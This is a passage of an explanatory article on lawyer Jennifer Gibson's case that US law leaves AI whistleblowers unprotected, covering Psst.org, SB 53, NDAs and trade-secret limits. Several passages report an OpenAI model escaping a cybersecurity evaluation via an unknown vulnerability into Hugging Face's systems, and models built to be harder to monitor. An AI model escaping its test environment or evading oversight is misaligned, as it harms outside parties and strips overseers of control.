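# Jennifer Gibson's case that US law leaves AI whistleblowers unprotected

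## Jennifer Gibson, Psst.org and what whistleblower law does

Jennifer Gibson is an American lawyer who represents whistleblowers, people who disclose wrongdoing or danger they have seen from inside an organisation. She is the executive director of Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech and government employees raise concerns. Gibson argues that US whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, so an AI company can punish an employee who warns of a danger that no law yet forbids. She asked an audience in October 2025, "If nothing is currently illegal in AI, how do you know you're covered?" She also asked how an employee would know when to report, or to whom (Wick, 2025, *Panel Highlights Growing Need for Whistleblower Protections Amid AI Boom*).

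Taken literally, "nothing" is too strong. Fraud is illegal at AI companies too, and California's governor had signed an AI safety law, SB 53, a few weeks before Gibson spoke. But she is worried about the engineer who thinks that a model is more dangerous than the company admits, or that managers rushed the testing. Often that engineer will not be able to name a law the company has broken.

Before she worked on AI, Gibson spent ten years at Reprieve, a human rights group based in Britain, where she investigated US drone strikes and represented the families of civilians killed in them. Groups like Reprieve used disclosures from national security whistleblowers to seek accountability for the strikes, and many of those whistleblowers went to jail with hardly any press attention. Civil society, she told TIME in January 2025, "failed to really protect the whistleblowers who came forward". She also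 noticed that people who came forward as a group tended to fare better than those who did so alone.

Gibson then became legal director of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers who work with journalists. Her clients there included Mark MacGann, the former Uber executive who leaked the Uber Files. In 2024 she founded Psst with Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras, who had also worked in whistleblower support. Psst (2026) announced her appointment as executive director on 27 February 2026.

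Gibson's view of the tech industry owes a lot to the case of Frances Haugen, who in 2021 took thousands of internal documents out of Facebook and gave them to regulators and the press. In GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, a late 2025 article from a network of investigative journalists, Gibson says the companies concluded, in her paraphrase, "We need to lock down our information better and surveil our employees better", rather than that they should behave better. This is her reading of their motives, and no company has admitted to it. Their behaviour is easier to document. Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reported that Meta had recently fired about 20 employees for leaking and that companies were increasingly splitting up information so that no one person sees all of it. Gibson says she now meets people who know something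 important, but not enough to risk everything for.

### What a whistleblower law settles

In every US state except Montana, a private employer may generally dismiss a worker "at will", meaning for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law prevents it. Courts in most states make a public-policy exception, for example for someone fired for refusing an order to commit a crime, but its scope varies widely between states. So a worker who embarrasses the company by telling the truth may well have no protection.

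Whistleblower statutes make exceptions to that default. They forbid retaliation, which means punishment for a disclosure, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or blacklisting. The ban applies only if the disclosure is protected, meaning that it meets the conditions of the particular statute. Those conditions differ because Congress has written these laws industry by industry, often after a scandal, and the states have added their own.

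The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, shows what the conditions look like:

1. Who is safe: employees of publicly traded companies and of their contractors.
2. What they may report: several kinds of fraud, and breaches of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.
3. Whom they may tell: a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.
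4. What they must believe: that the conduct broke one of those laws. The belief has to be reasonable, but it does not have to be right.
5. What they can win if the company retaliates: their job back, lost pay and compensation for other losses.

A worker who fails to meet any one of the conditions loses the case. One condition is who the worker is. Wick reports Gibson's complaint that SB 53 covers only people "working on catastrophic risk" and leaves out contractors. Another is whom the worker told. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also forbids retaliation against people who report securities violations, and it offers better remedies. But the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it protects only those who have gone to the SEC, which excludes an employee who told only the boss.

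Gibson's argument is mainly about what people may report. Sarbanes-Oxley protects a disclosure only if it concerns a suspected breach of law. Employees who reasonably but mistakenly believe their company broke a law can still be protected, but the act does little for an engineer who thinks conduct is dangerous and knows it is lawful. Federal civil servants have broader protection because they may also report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even where nobody has broken a law. In June 2025, Gibson co-wrote a paper with a legal analysis of how far private AI employees have similar protection.

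Whistleblowers also face a practical choice about whom to tell, and there are three levels of disclosure. Internal disclosure goes to a manager, a compliance office or a company hotline. It gives the company a chance to fix the problem quickly, but it also reveals who is unhappy. Employees of AI companies have had little information to help them decide whether to trust this route. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post from mid-2025, found that five of the six companies it looked at did not publish their whistleblowing policies.

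Whistleblowers can disclose information to a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. Some agencies pay for information. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), people whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. But an agency has to want the information, and the current administration has sent mixed signals. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, says the administration has generally cut back enforcement and played down whistleblower awards, but its SEC and Justice Department have signalled an interest in policing AI-related conduct. Congress can hear from anyone about any conduct, legal or illegal. The House's Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises members and committees on how to work with whistleblowers, and its *2025 Whistleblower Ombuds Annual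 Report* says two thirds of House offices used its services that year.

Public disclosure, whether to journalists, campaign groups or the world at large, can achieve the most but has the least statutory protection. Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, the web page through which strangers can send her an encrypted tip, carries a warning that going to journalists first can, in some cases, waive legal protection in the United States. People tend to learn too late how much the order matters, which is much of the reason Psst wants them to consult a lawyer before they talk to a reporter.

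### How Psst's safe works

Psst exists to solve what Gibson calls the "first mover problem". Several people at a company may share a worry, but each keeps quiet because the first to speak takes most of the risk, so they never find out about each other. MacGann waited months before he disclosed anything about Uber, hoping a colleague would go first.

Even when insiders do talk to someone, their information may not reach the public. In CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025), Gibson describes three insiders at Meta who each had part of the information on how the company moderated posts about the war in Gaza. Each took their part to a different journalist or, in one case, to a campaign group, and the story never came out.

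Psst runs an online deposit box called the Safe, which opened on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Psst first tells workers to get off any computer, phone or network provided by their employer, and to check that their own device has no work software on it. They then write down their concern, anonymously if they like, and the Safe encrypts it. They can ask to hear from a lawyer straight away, free of charge, ask to hear from one only if somebody else deposits a similar concern, or store a dated record of what they saw and decide later.

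If two deposits match, Psst's lawyers contact both people and, if both agree, bring them together to discuss their options. These include suing, going to a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist, or doing nothing. Psst helps those who go public plan how to tell the story, with or without names. Its lawyers work for free, or on contingency if a case might win money, for example when someone has been fired.

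In the version TIME described, depositors pick their industry, employer and subject from drop-down menus, and Psst's lawyers look for matches. Jones found that staff were still doing the matching themselves in August 2025, while an algorithm was in development. As of December 2026, Psst's *Safe* page still lists encrypted pattern recognition as a feature of "upcoming versions".

Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a prototype of a better design, which engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built with Psst in 2025. The worker's own device encrypts the report and splits it into fragments, which go to separate servers controlled by different organisations, so no single server can read it. Psst cannot read any report until enough have arrived about the same company and the same issue. The servers then release their fragments to Psst, which can reassemble and decrypt the reports.

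The Harvard team also worked on the harder problem of proving that an anonymous person works where they say they do. In one of its solutions, the software generates a random grocery list, which the worker emails from their office account to a personal one. The signature that the company's mail server automatically attaches shows that the message came from a company address, while to the employer the email looks like an ordinary shopping list. Psst has since advertised a contract of about three months for an engineer to build the next version of the Safe.

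Psst takes on cases where nobody has obviously broken a law. AIWI's *Psst*, its entry in a directory for AI insiders, describes long experience with concerns that are "perhaps not illegal" but that the public or a regulator ought to know about, and says almost everything in AI falls into that category. In Psst's first case, for example, former Microsoft employees revealed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while advertising the same technology as a way to cut carbon emissions. Selling software to an oil company is legal, even if one finds this hypocritical. By contrast, Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, sued Meta in September 2025, alleging that it had ignored serious security flaws. Psst helped him find a lawyer. It turns away ordinary workplace disputes and cases that involve classified information.

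Gibson told GIJN in late 2025 that Psst had received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of the Safe. She hoped for a couple of hundred by the end of the second year. Psst does not appear to have published a newer count. Demand has grown elsewhere. The Signals Network, Gibson's former employer, received 556 requests in 2025, up 268% on the year before, according to its *2025*. Its *Awareness & More People Speaking Up* adds that requests more than tripled in early 2026 and that partner organisations report similar trends.

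The number of matches is more informative, and in late 2025 it was "at least one". A match needs two people at the same employer with the same worry, and 55 deposits spread across the tech industry and the government will not produce many such pairs. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. The evidence so far supports Psst as a free law clinic for nervous insiders, but there is little evidence yet that collective disclosure works at scale.

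### What the safe cannot do

Gibson acknowledges that the Safe is not completely secure. In the version TIME examined, a Psst lawyer has access to the decryption key, so an adversary could sue Psst to try to get it. The Safe also runs in a web browser, which makes it slightly easier to attack than a messaging app like Signal. The Harvard design, which has not yet been built into the product, would solve much of the first problem.

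Psst relies heavily on legal privilege, the rule that keeps confidential talks between lawyer and client out of an opponent's hands. Privilege attaches to requests for legal advice, so Psst has depositors confirm that they want such advice when they choose to hear from a lawyer now or after a match. Someone who only stores a note for later makes no such confirmation, and it is less clear that privilege covers the note, although Psst's home page describes the whole Safe as privileged. Privilege also works only against opponents who respect the law, and Gibson knows from a decade of work on covert killings that some do not. She defends Psst's approach on the grounds that the status quo is riskier still.

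The last limit, and the most important for her wider argument, is that matching employees with one another does not give them more legal protection. Acting together makes it harder for a company to work out who talked, and makes the experience less lonely. Holly Alpine, one of the former Microsoft employees, told the October 2025 panel that whistleblowers who had acted alone said it ruined their lives, while those who had acted together called it the most important thing they had ever done. These are anecdotes, though they fit what Gibson saw in her own cases. But matched employees can still lose their jobs once the company identifies them, and if a statute requires a violation of law, a group that warns of a lawful danger is no better protected than one person.

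## Whether US law protects warnings about lawful dangers

The best-known statement of the problem is "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A year later, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) turned this complaint into a legal argument in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. Gibson shares the argument with four co-authors. The five came from four advocacy groups, with Gibson and Kristin Brown representing Psst.

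The violation requirement is a rule that protects a disclosure only if it reports a suspected breach of law. Congress has passed whistleblower laws for aviation, food safety, nuclear power, mining and several other industries, but not for AI. The federal laws that cut across industries mostly concern fraud. Most states have a public-policy exception to at-will employment, but according to Wilson and colleagues, courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute that the employer broke. No federal law governs the development of dangerous AI, so an employee who sees a danger has few laws to cite.

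Whistleblower laws in other industries also require a report to concern a violation. The aviation law protects reports that someone broke an air safety rule. The requirement does little harm there because the regulator has written rules for almost everything that can go wrong with an aircraft. AI has few rules, so the same requirement excludes much of what an engineer would want to report.

In the law review note *Filling the A.I. Gap*, Kiefer (2025) separately reached much the same conclusion and found a similar gap in EU law. Wilson and colleagues are also more careful than Gibson is in her line about nothing being illegal. They say AI employees may have protection in some situations but cannot count on it.

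### One warning under each law

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, published in August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch described how an OpenAI model had recently broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say it is unclear whether an employee who foresaw this and told a government body beforehand would have been protected. (Ganz and Koch also co-wrote the 2025 paper, so this is not an independent opinion.) The answer varies from law to law, so suppose that she is an engineer in California at a lab that is not publicly traded.

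Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect the engineer, because her lab is not a listed company. Even at a listed company, a weak test environment is not in itself fraud or a breach of an SEC rule. Dodd-Frank can cover private companies, because they also sell shares to investors, but it would not protect an engineer who warned a cybersecurity agency instead of the SEC.

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act gives civil servants the right to report a substantial and specific danger. If she worked for the government, her warning would fit that description almost perfectly, and she would have a good claim to protection.

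Congress has sometimes given private workers similar rights. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point to the rail safety statute, which protects a worker who reports "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects workers in most industries who complain to the safety regulator, but it covers workplace hazards, and the dangers AI whistleblowers warn about are to people outside the workplace.

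That leaves state law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls California Labor Code section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for employees at frontier AI companies, most of which are based in the state. The section protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. The engineer could argue that an intrusion into Hugging Face would break computer-crime laws. She would probably struggle to make that case, because those laws mostly punish people who deliberately enter a system without permission, nobody at the lab wants the model to do so, and the intrusion has not happened yet. She also could not know before she spoke whether the law would protect her.

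The Institute gives a starker example, in which safety testers find that a model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make bioweapons, and the company releases it anyway. Unless the release broke some law, section 1102.5 would not protect a tester who told the government about it.

The engineer's last resort would be to sue for wrongful dismissal under the public-policy exception. Wilson and colleagues may be too pessimistic about this exception. According to the Institute for Law & AI, whistleblowing often qualifies when it makes the public safer. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labour law blog OnLabor, also thinks that an employee fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might win. But the result depends so much on the state, the judge and the facts that even a lawyer may be unable to predict it, so the exception may not reassure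 an engineer who needs the salary.

### Attaullah Baig's suit against Meta

Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, looked better placed than the engineer because he did accuse his employer of breaking the law. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, which identifies Gibson as an attorney for him, reports his allegations that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that account takeovers affected 100,000 users a day. He believed Meta was flouting securities laws and a Federal Trade Commission order, under which it had paid a $5 billion penalty and had to strengthen its privacy protections. Gibson said Meta could have fixed the problems or attacked the messenger, and "they chose the latter". Meta says it dismissed Baig for poor performance.

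Baig sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, and in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the claim but allowed him to amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules on cybersecurity disclosure, and had not set out the elements of securities or wire fraud. She also found that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*.

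Baig has since amended the complaint repeatedly. In late October 2026, Meta asked the court to permanently dismiss the fourth version. Meta argues that this version repeats theories the court has already rejected and still does not show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his disclosures (Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). Beeler ruled on what Baig had pleaded, not on whether WhatsApp was insecure or why Meta fired him.

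Gibson's question concerns dangers that break no law, but this case shows that an employee who reports an unlawful danger can also lose protection by using the wrong statute. Baig could name an order that he thought Meta was breaking, but Sarbanes-Oxley protects only reports of certain kinds of illegality, and breaching a privacy order is not one of them. Section 1102.5 has no such list and appears, on its face, to fit that part of his complaint better.

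### The case that existing law goes further

Defenders of the existing law can argue that it protects people who are reasonably mistaken. Section 1102.5 requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill. So the engineer keeps her protection if she is reasonably mistaken about computer-crime law. But this standard helps least the people who check the law first, because an engineer who learns from a lawyer that no law applies will find it hard to claim later that she reasonably believed one did.

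Some states have also dropped the violation requirement. New York protects private-sector workers who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Wilson and colleagues mention New York in their introduction to whistleblower law, but not where they describe the gap. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state exception, but Bullock and Arnold quote an Illinois statute with a very similar test. The engineer would have a good case if she worked in Manhattan or Chicago. These laws show that a legislature can protect such warnings in every industry, but they don't help an employee in San Francisco.

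A warning about a lawful danger may also reveal fraud, because companies that do dangerous things often deceive somebody about them, and deception is frequently illegal. Suppose a lab publicly promises to test its models thoroughly, raises money from investors who rely on the promise, and then skips the tests. It may have committed securities fraud, and if so, an employee who reports the skipped tests to the SEC is reporting a violation. Such reports cover much of what worries AI employees.

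Wilson and colleagues attribute this theory to a complaint that OpenAI employees made to the SEC in July 2024, but this looks like a mistake. Their footnote cites a 2023 article, written before the complaint, by Alexis Ronickher and Matthew LaGarde of Katz Banks Kumin, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. A paragraph earlier, they summarize the complaint as being about contracts that discouraged employees from talking to regulators. The investor theory seems to be an argument by experienced lawyers rather than an allegation by the OpenAI employees.

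The fraud argument is still a good one, but Wilson and colleagues point out that it works only if the company has promised something. A lab that openly called its models dangerous and built them anyway might have misled nobody, so fraud law is less likely to catch it than a lab that lied about the danger.

Ronickher now puts more weight on the gaps. The 2023 article was titled *Despite Regulation Lag, AI Whistleblowers Have Protections*. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), she and her colleague Isabel Rothberg write that most AI whistleblowers "remain vulnerable to career retaliation and financial ruin". They were arguing for new legislation, and they still list Sarbanes-Oxley and state laws as possible protections. The two positions are compatible, because a skilled lawyer may be able to bring a dismissal under the fraud laws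 afterwards, but the employee has to decide whether to speak without knowing if that will work.

### Gibson's criticisms of SB 53

California lawmakers passed SB 53 three months after the paper appeared. The bill removes the violation requirement for some AI employees. The table compares the bill's whistleblower provisions with the older section 1102.5. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the SB 53 provisions, and Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) describes the remedies under section 1102.5.

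| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is safe | Employees in California, in any industry | Employees of frontier developers who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| What they may report | A breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53's duties on developers |
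| Whom they may tell | A government agency, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
| What they must believe | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable cause to believe it |
| What they can win | Damages and attorney's fees; the employer also faces a $10,000 civil penalty | Attorney's fees and court orders against the retaliation; the text does not mention damages |

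A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

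At the October 2025 panel, Gibson called these protections "limited" and "ambiguous", as Wick reported. "Limited" is plainly fair. Gantt gives the example of an employee who discovers that a chatbot makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to psychotic episodes. That is a serious danger to public health, but it would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. A model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives would probably not count either. The Institute for Law & AI used that example to criticize an earlier draft, and it still applies to the final text. Gibson is also right about contractors, whose removal the Assembly committee lists among the changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

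The engineer in the example is only slightly better protected than before. Her warning concerns a kind of event the law mentions, since it lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control. But she needs reasonable cause to believe that the escape could hurt more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and a break-in at one software company may fall far below those thresholds. She must also hold a job the law covers and report to a recipient it names. SB 53 has California's Office of Emergency Services collect reports of critical safety incidents, including from the public, but the provision that protects warnings of danger does not name that office as a recipient. If she wrote there instead of to the Attorney General, she might lose her protection.

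"Ambiguous" is fair too, mostly because of the definition of a covered employee. A member of a safety testing team clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a security engineer does, or a researcher who trains the model and sometimes fixes dangerous behaviour. Courts must read the act liberally, which favours the employee. The act does not specify how probable a disaster must be to count as a "foreseeable and material risk", and AI researchers disagree widely about these probabilities.

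The law is stronger in other respects than Gibson's two words suggest. Once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights. Luskin (2025) counts this requirement among the law's merits, even in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

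SB 53 is weaker on remedies. Ronickher and Rothberg complain that it does not explicitly let whistleblowers recover money for lost income or distress. An employee who reports a breach of SB 53 can also sue under section 1102.5, which does provide damages. But an employee who warns of a lawful danger generally cannot, because section 1102.5 still requires a violation. The lack of damages therefore matters most to the people lawmakers wrote the new protection for. A court might still allow damages, perhaps by treating SB 53 as a public policy that supports a wrongful dismissal claim, but employees cannot count on that yet.

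### What has narrowed the gap, and what could widen it

SB 53 may help AI employees more through the duties it puts on companies than through its whistleblower provisions. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover cybersecurity and the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the company uses it internally. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Each breach can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

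Breaching these duties is illegal, so employees can report it as a violation. If the engineer's lab has promised in its framework to isolate models during dangerous tests, and she sees managers skip that step, she can report a breach of SB 53 without showing that anyone might die. She does not have to be a covered employee, because the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, expressly preserves the right of other employees to report such breaches under section 1102.5. So Gibson's description of a law for people "working on catastrophic risk" is accurate for warnings about lawful dangers but too narrow for reports of violations.

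The duties also resolve part of Wilson and colleagues' objection to the investor theory. A large developer can no longer avoid making safety promises, because the law requires it to publish some, but it can still make weak ones. The Assembly committee notes that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. An engineer who thinks the framework is inadequate therefore has no violation to report if the company is following it.

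The second change is Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, which the Associated Press covered in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Anthropic employees who believe that the company is misleading shareholders about safety can now claim Sarbanes-Oxley's protection, even if they tell only a supervisor. Employees of Google and Meta already could, so Wilson and colleagues' remark that many AI companies are privately held never applied to the whole industry. Listed companies also tell investors a lot about their risks, so employees have more statements to compare with what they see at work. But Meta was already listed when it dismissed Baig. An Anthropic engineer would have to explain how a safety failure amounted to fraud or broke an SEC rule, and it would be wise to do so in the original report rather than add the explanation to a lawsuit later.

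Much of this progress depends on state law, which Congress can override. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to block states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a federal act could preempt it, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Earlier that month the National Whistleblower Center, Psst and eight other organisations opposed preemption in a letter to congressional leaders, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They warned that whistleblowers would lose the state safety standards that define what they can report, the protection for reporting breaches of those standards, and SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophic risk where nobody has broken a law.

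How much protection would be lost depends on the wording of the federal act. Section 1102.5 is general employment law, so Congress could override state AI rules without changing it. But the section protects reports of lawbreaking, and it would no longer cover conduct that only those rules had prohibited. Unless Congress replaced them, the engineer would again have to argue that a model's escape might be a computer crime.

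## How NDAs, trade-secret claims and retaliation keep employees silent

Gibson's second claim is that contracts and fear keep many employees quiet regardless of their statutory protections. At the October 2025 panel she criticised the tech industry's non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid sharing an employer's confidential information. According to Wick's report of her remarks, more than 70% of tech workers have to sign one, and agreements that once protected trade secrets are now "effectively gagging someone to protect the brand".

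Wick gives no source for the 70%, and it isn't clear which workers it covers. The figure would not prove much anyway, because nearly every engineer at an AI lab handles code that the company has good reason to keep secret, and one would expect nearly all of them to sign an NDA. The part about the brand is more serious, but it fits a non-disparagement clause better than an NDA, since such a clause forbids criticising an employer whether or not the criticism reveals a secret.

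### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years and resigned in April 2024, worried that the company was neglecting safety. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement that permanently barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote at the time that he wasn't sure what he would want to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to be able to say it.

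Outsiders heard so little about the agreement because it barred anyone who signed from mentioning it. OpenAI appears to have threatened people's equity in this way since 2017.

On 17 May 2024 Vox published an investigation by Kelsey Piper into OpenAI's exit agreements. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it had never done so, promised to drop the clause from its standard exit agreements and released most of the people who had signed. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity, though Vox reported that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on it.

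OpenAI had already given way when the "Right to Warn" letter came out on 4 June, though Wilson and colleagues credit the letter with this retreat. One man's refusal and one journalist's article brought it about within days. That speed is encouraging, but the retreat changed one company's practice and not the law. Anthropic had similar terms in its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce them in older agreements.

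Other companies still enforce such contracts. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, published a critical book about the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting it. Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes her on stage in London, sealing her lips and gesturing to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

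In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC that relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids companies to impede people from telling the agency about possible securities violations. According to Wilson and colleagues, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses, made employees waive whistleblower awards and required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Transformer reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about the complaint, and Grassley wrote separately to ask, among other things, how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities.

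The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint, but it usually keeps its investigations confidential, so this doesn't show that the complaint failed. Even a successful complaint would do little for someone who wants to warn about a danger that breaks no law, because the rule protects communication with the SEC about securities law. An NDA that stopped an engineer from telling a health agency about a model's capabilities with pathogens would not obviously violate the rule.

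California law has the same weakness. Bullock and Arnold point out that section 1102.5 bans company policies that prevent whistleblowing, but only when the employee is reporting a violation. SB 53 extends the ban to contracts that stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. In it, OpenAI prohibits retaliation and tells employees they may report to government agencies. The Information, quoted on AIWI's press page, reported that the revision partly or fully met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations and linked to the California Attorney General's whistleblowing hotline. AIWI still worries that the promise not to retaliate may not be binding.

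### When a warning contains a trade secret

Trade-secret law can restrict an employee who never signed an NDA. US law generally treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A method for training models easily qualifies, and a method for testing them might too if it gives the lab an advantage.

Wilson and colleagues argue that the result of a test is different. If testers find that a model gives excellent help to someone making a bioweapon, a rival who hears this learns almost nothing useful. The news would hurt the lab's reputation, but it wouldn't give away a competitive technique. So an employee may be able to disclose the result without revealing a trade secret.

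This works less well when the danger comes from the technique itself. In September 2026 The Information reported on concerns that OpenAI had built its latest model, Astra, in a way that would make it harder to monitor. An employee could tell a regulator that monitoring had become harder. But to persuade an expert that the problem was serious and would get worse, the employee would probably have to explain the design, which a competitor would like to know.

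The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 addresses part of this problem by giving whistleblowers immunity from trade-secret claims under certain conditions. They can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or they can file it in court under seal. The California engineer who thinks a model could escape from its test environment could therefore send a diagram of that environment to a cybersecurity agency in confidence, if she suspects a violation. If she knows that a flimsy test environment is legal, she does not qualify, because she is not reporting a suspected violation.

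The act therefore has the same gap that Gibson criticizes in the whistleblower statutes. Wilson and colleagues mention this condition only in their list of reforms. When they first describe the immunity, they explain whom the whistleblower may tell but not what the report must be about.

The immunity also doesn't stop the lab from firing the engineer, and it applies to trade-secret law, not to a claim that she broke her contract. The lab might struggle to show that a confidential letter to a government agency cost it any money, so she is probably at greater risk of losing her job and paying legal bills than of paying damages.

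### The case for confidentiality

Companies have real reasons to limit what employees disclose. Transformer's article is sympathetic to whistleblowers, but says that executives "rightly fear" making their companies unmanageable, or giving staff licence to release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. OpenAI made a similar argument in October 2026 when it defended its dismissal of three researchers, saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

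The argument is stronger for AI than for many industries. Wilson and colleagues themselves mention how cheaply someone can steal a model. Some safety findings are also dangerous to publish, since readers could copy the methods in a report on how testers extracted bioweapons advice. Researchers who expect every half-finished result to reach a newspaper will also write less down, which is bad for safety.

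The paper's best reply is that a whistleblower can report a secret to the authorities without making it public. Competitors learn nothing, and the law can still forbid leaks to the press. This answers most of the worry about theft if agencies keep secrets well, but it does less to answer the worry that colleagues will stop speaking candidly.

The paper also says that whistleblowers have rarely harmed a company by revealing its trade secrets, and that when they did, the secret was part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood tests did not work. That may be true, but it's weak evidence that the risk is small, because if NDAs silence people as effectively as Gibson believes, there would be few examples even if the risk were large. The paper also cites a Business Insider article about employers who used trade-secret law against people who had spoken out, so some companies do see a conflict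 between whistleblowing and protecting trade secrets.

Finally, they offer as a precedent the Process Safety Management rule, which they say nuclear facilities must follow and which requires employers to share trade secrets for the sake of safety. The rule is a federal workplace standard for highly hazardous chemicals, and it mostly concerns places like refineries and chemical plants. It would cover a nuclear site, if at all, because of the chemicals held there. The rule does require employers to give trade-secret information to the people who investigate incidents and audit compliance, and it lets employers make them sign confidentiality agreements.

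So it is a decent precedent for letting safety inspectors see secrets, but a poor one for whistleblowing. The employer gives the information to people with an assigned safety role, and nobody gains a right to take it to the government on their own initiative. The nearest equivalent in AI is an outside evaluator such as METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate its model's break-in at Hugging Face.

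### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

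After the three published a letter about their dismissal, OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News reported that OpenAI denied the firings had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out".

The letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives more detail:

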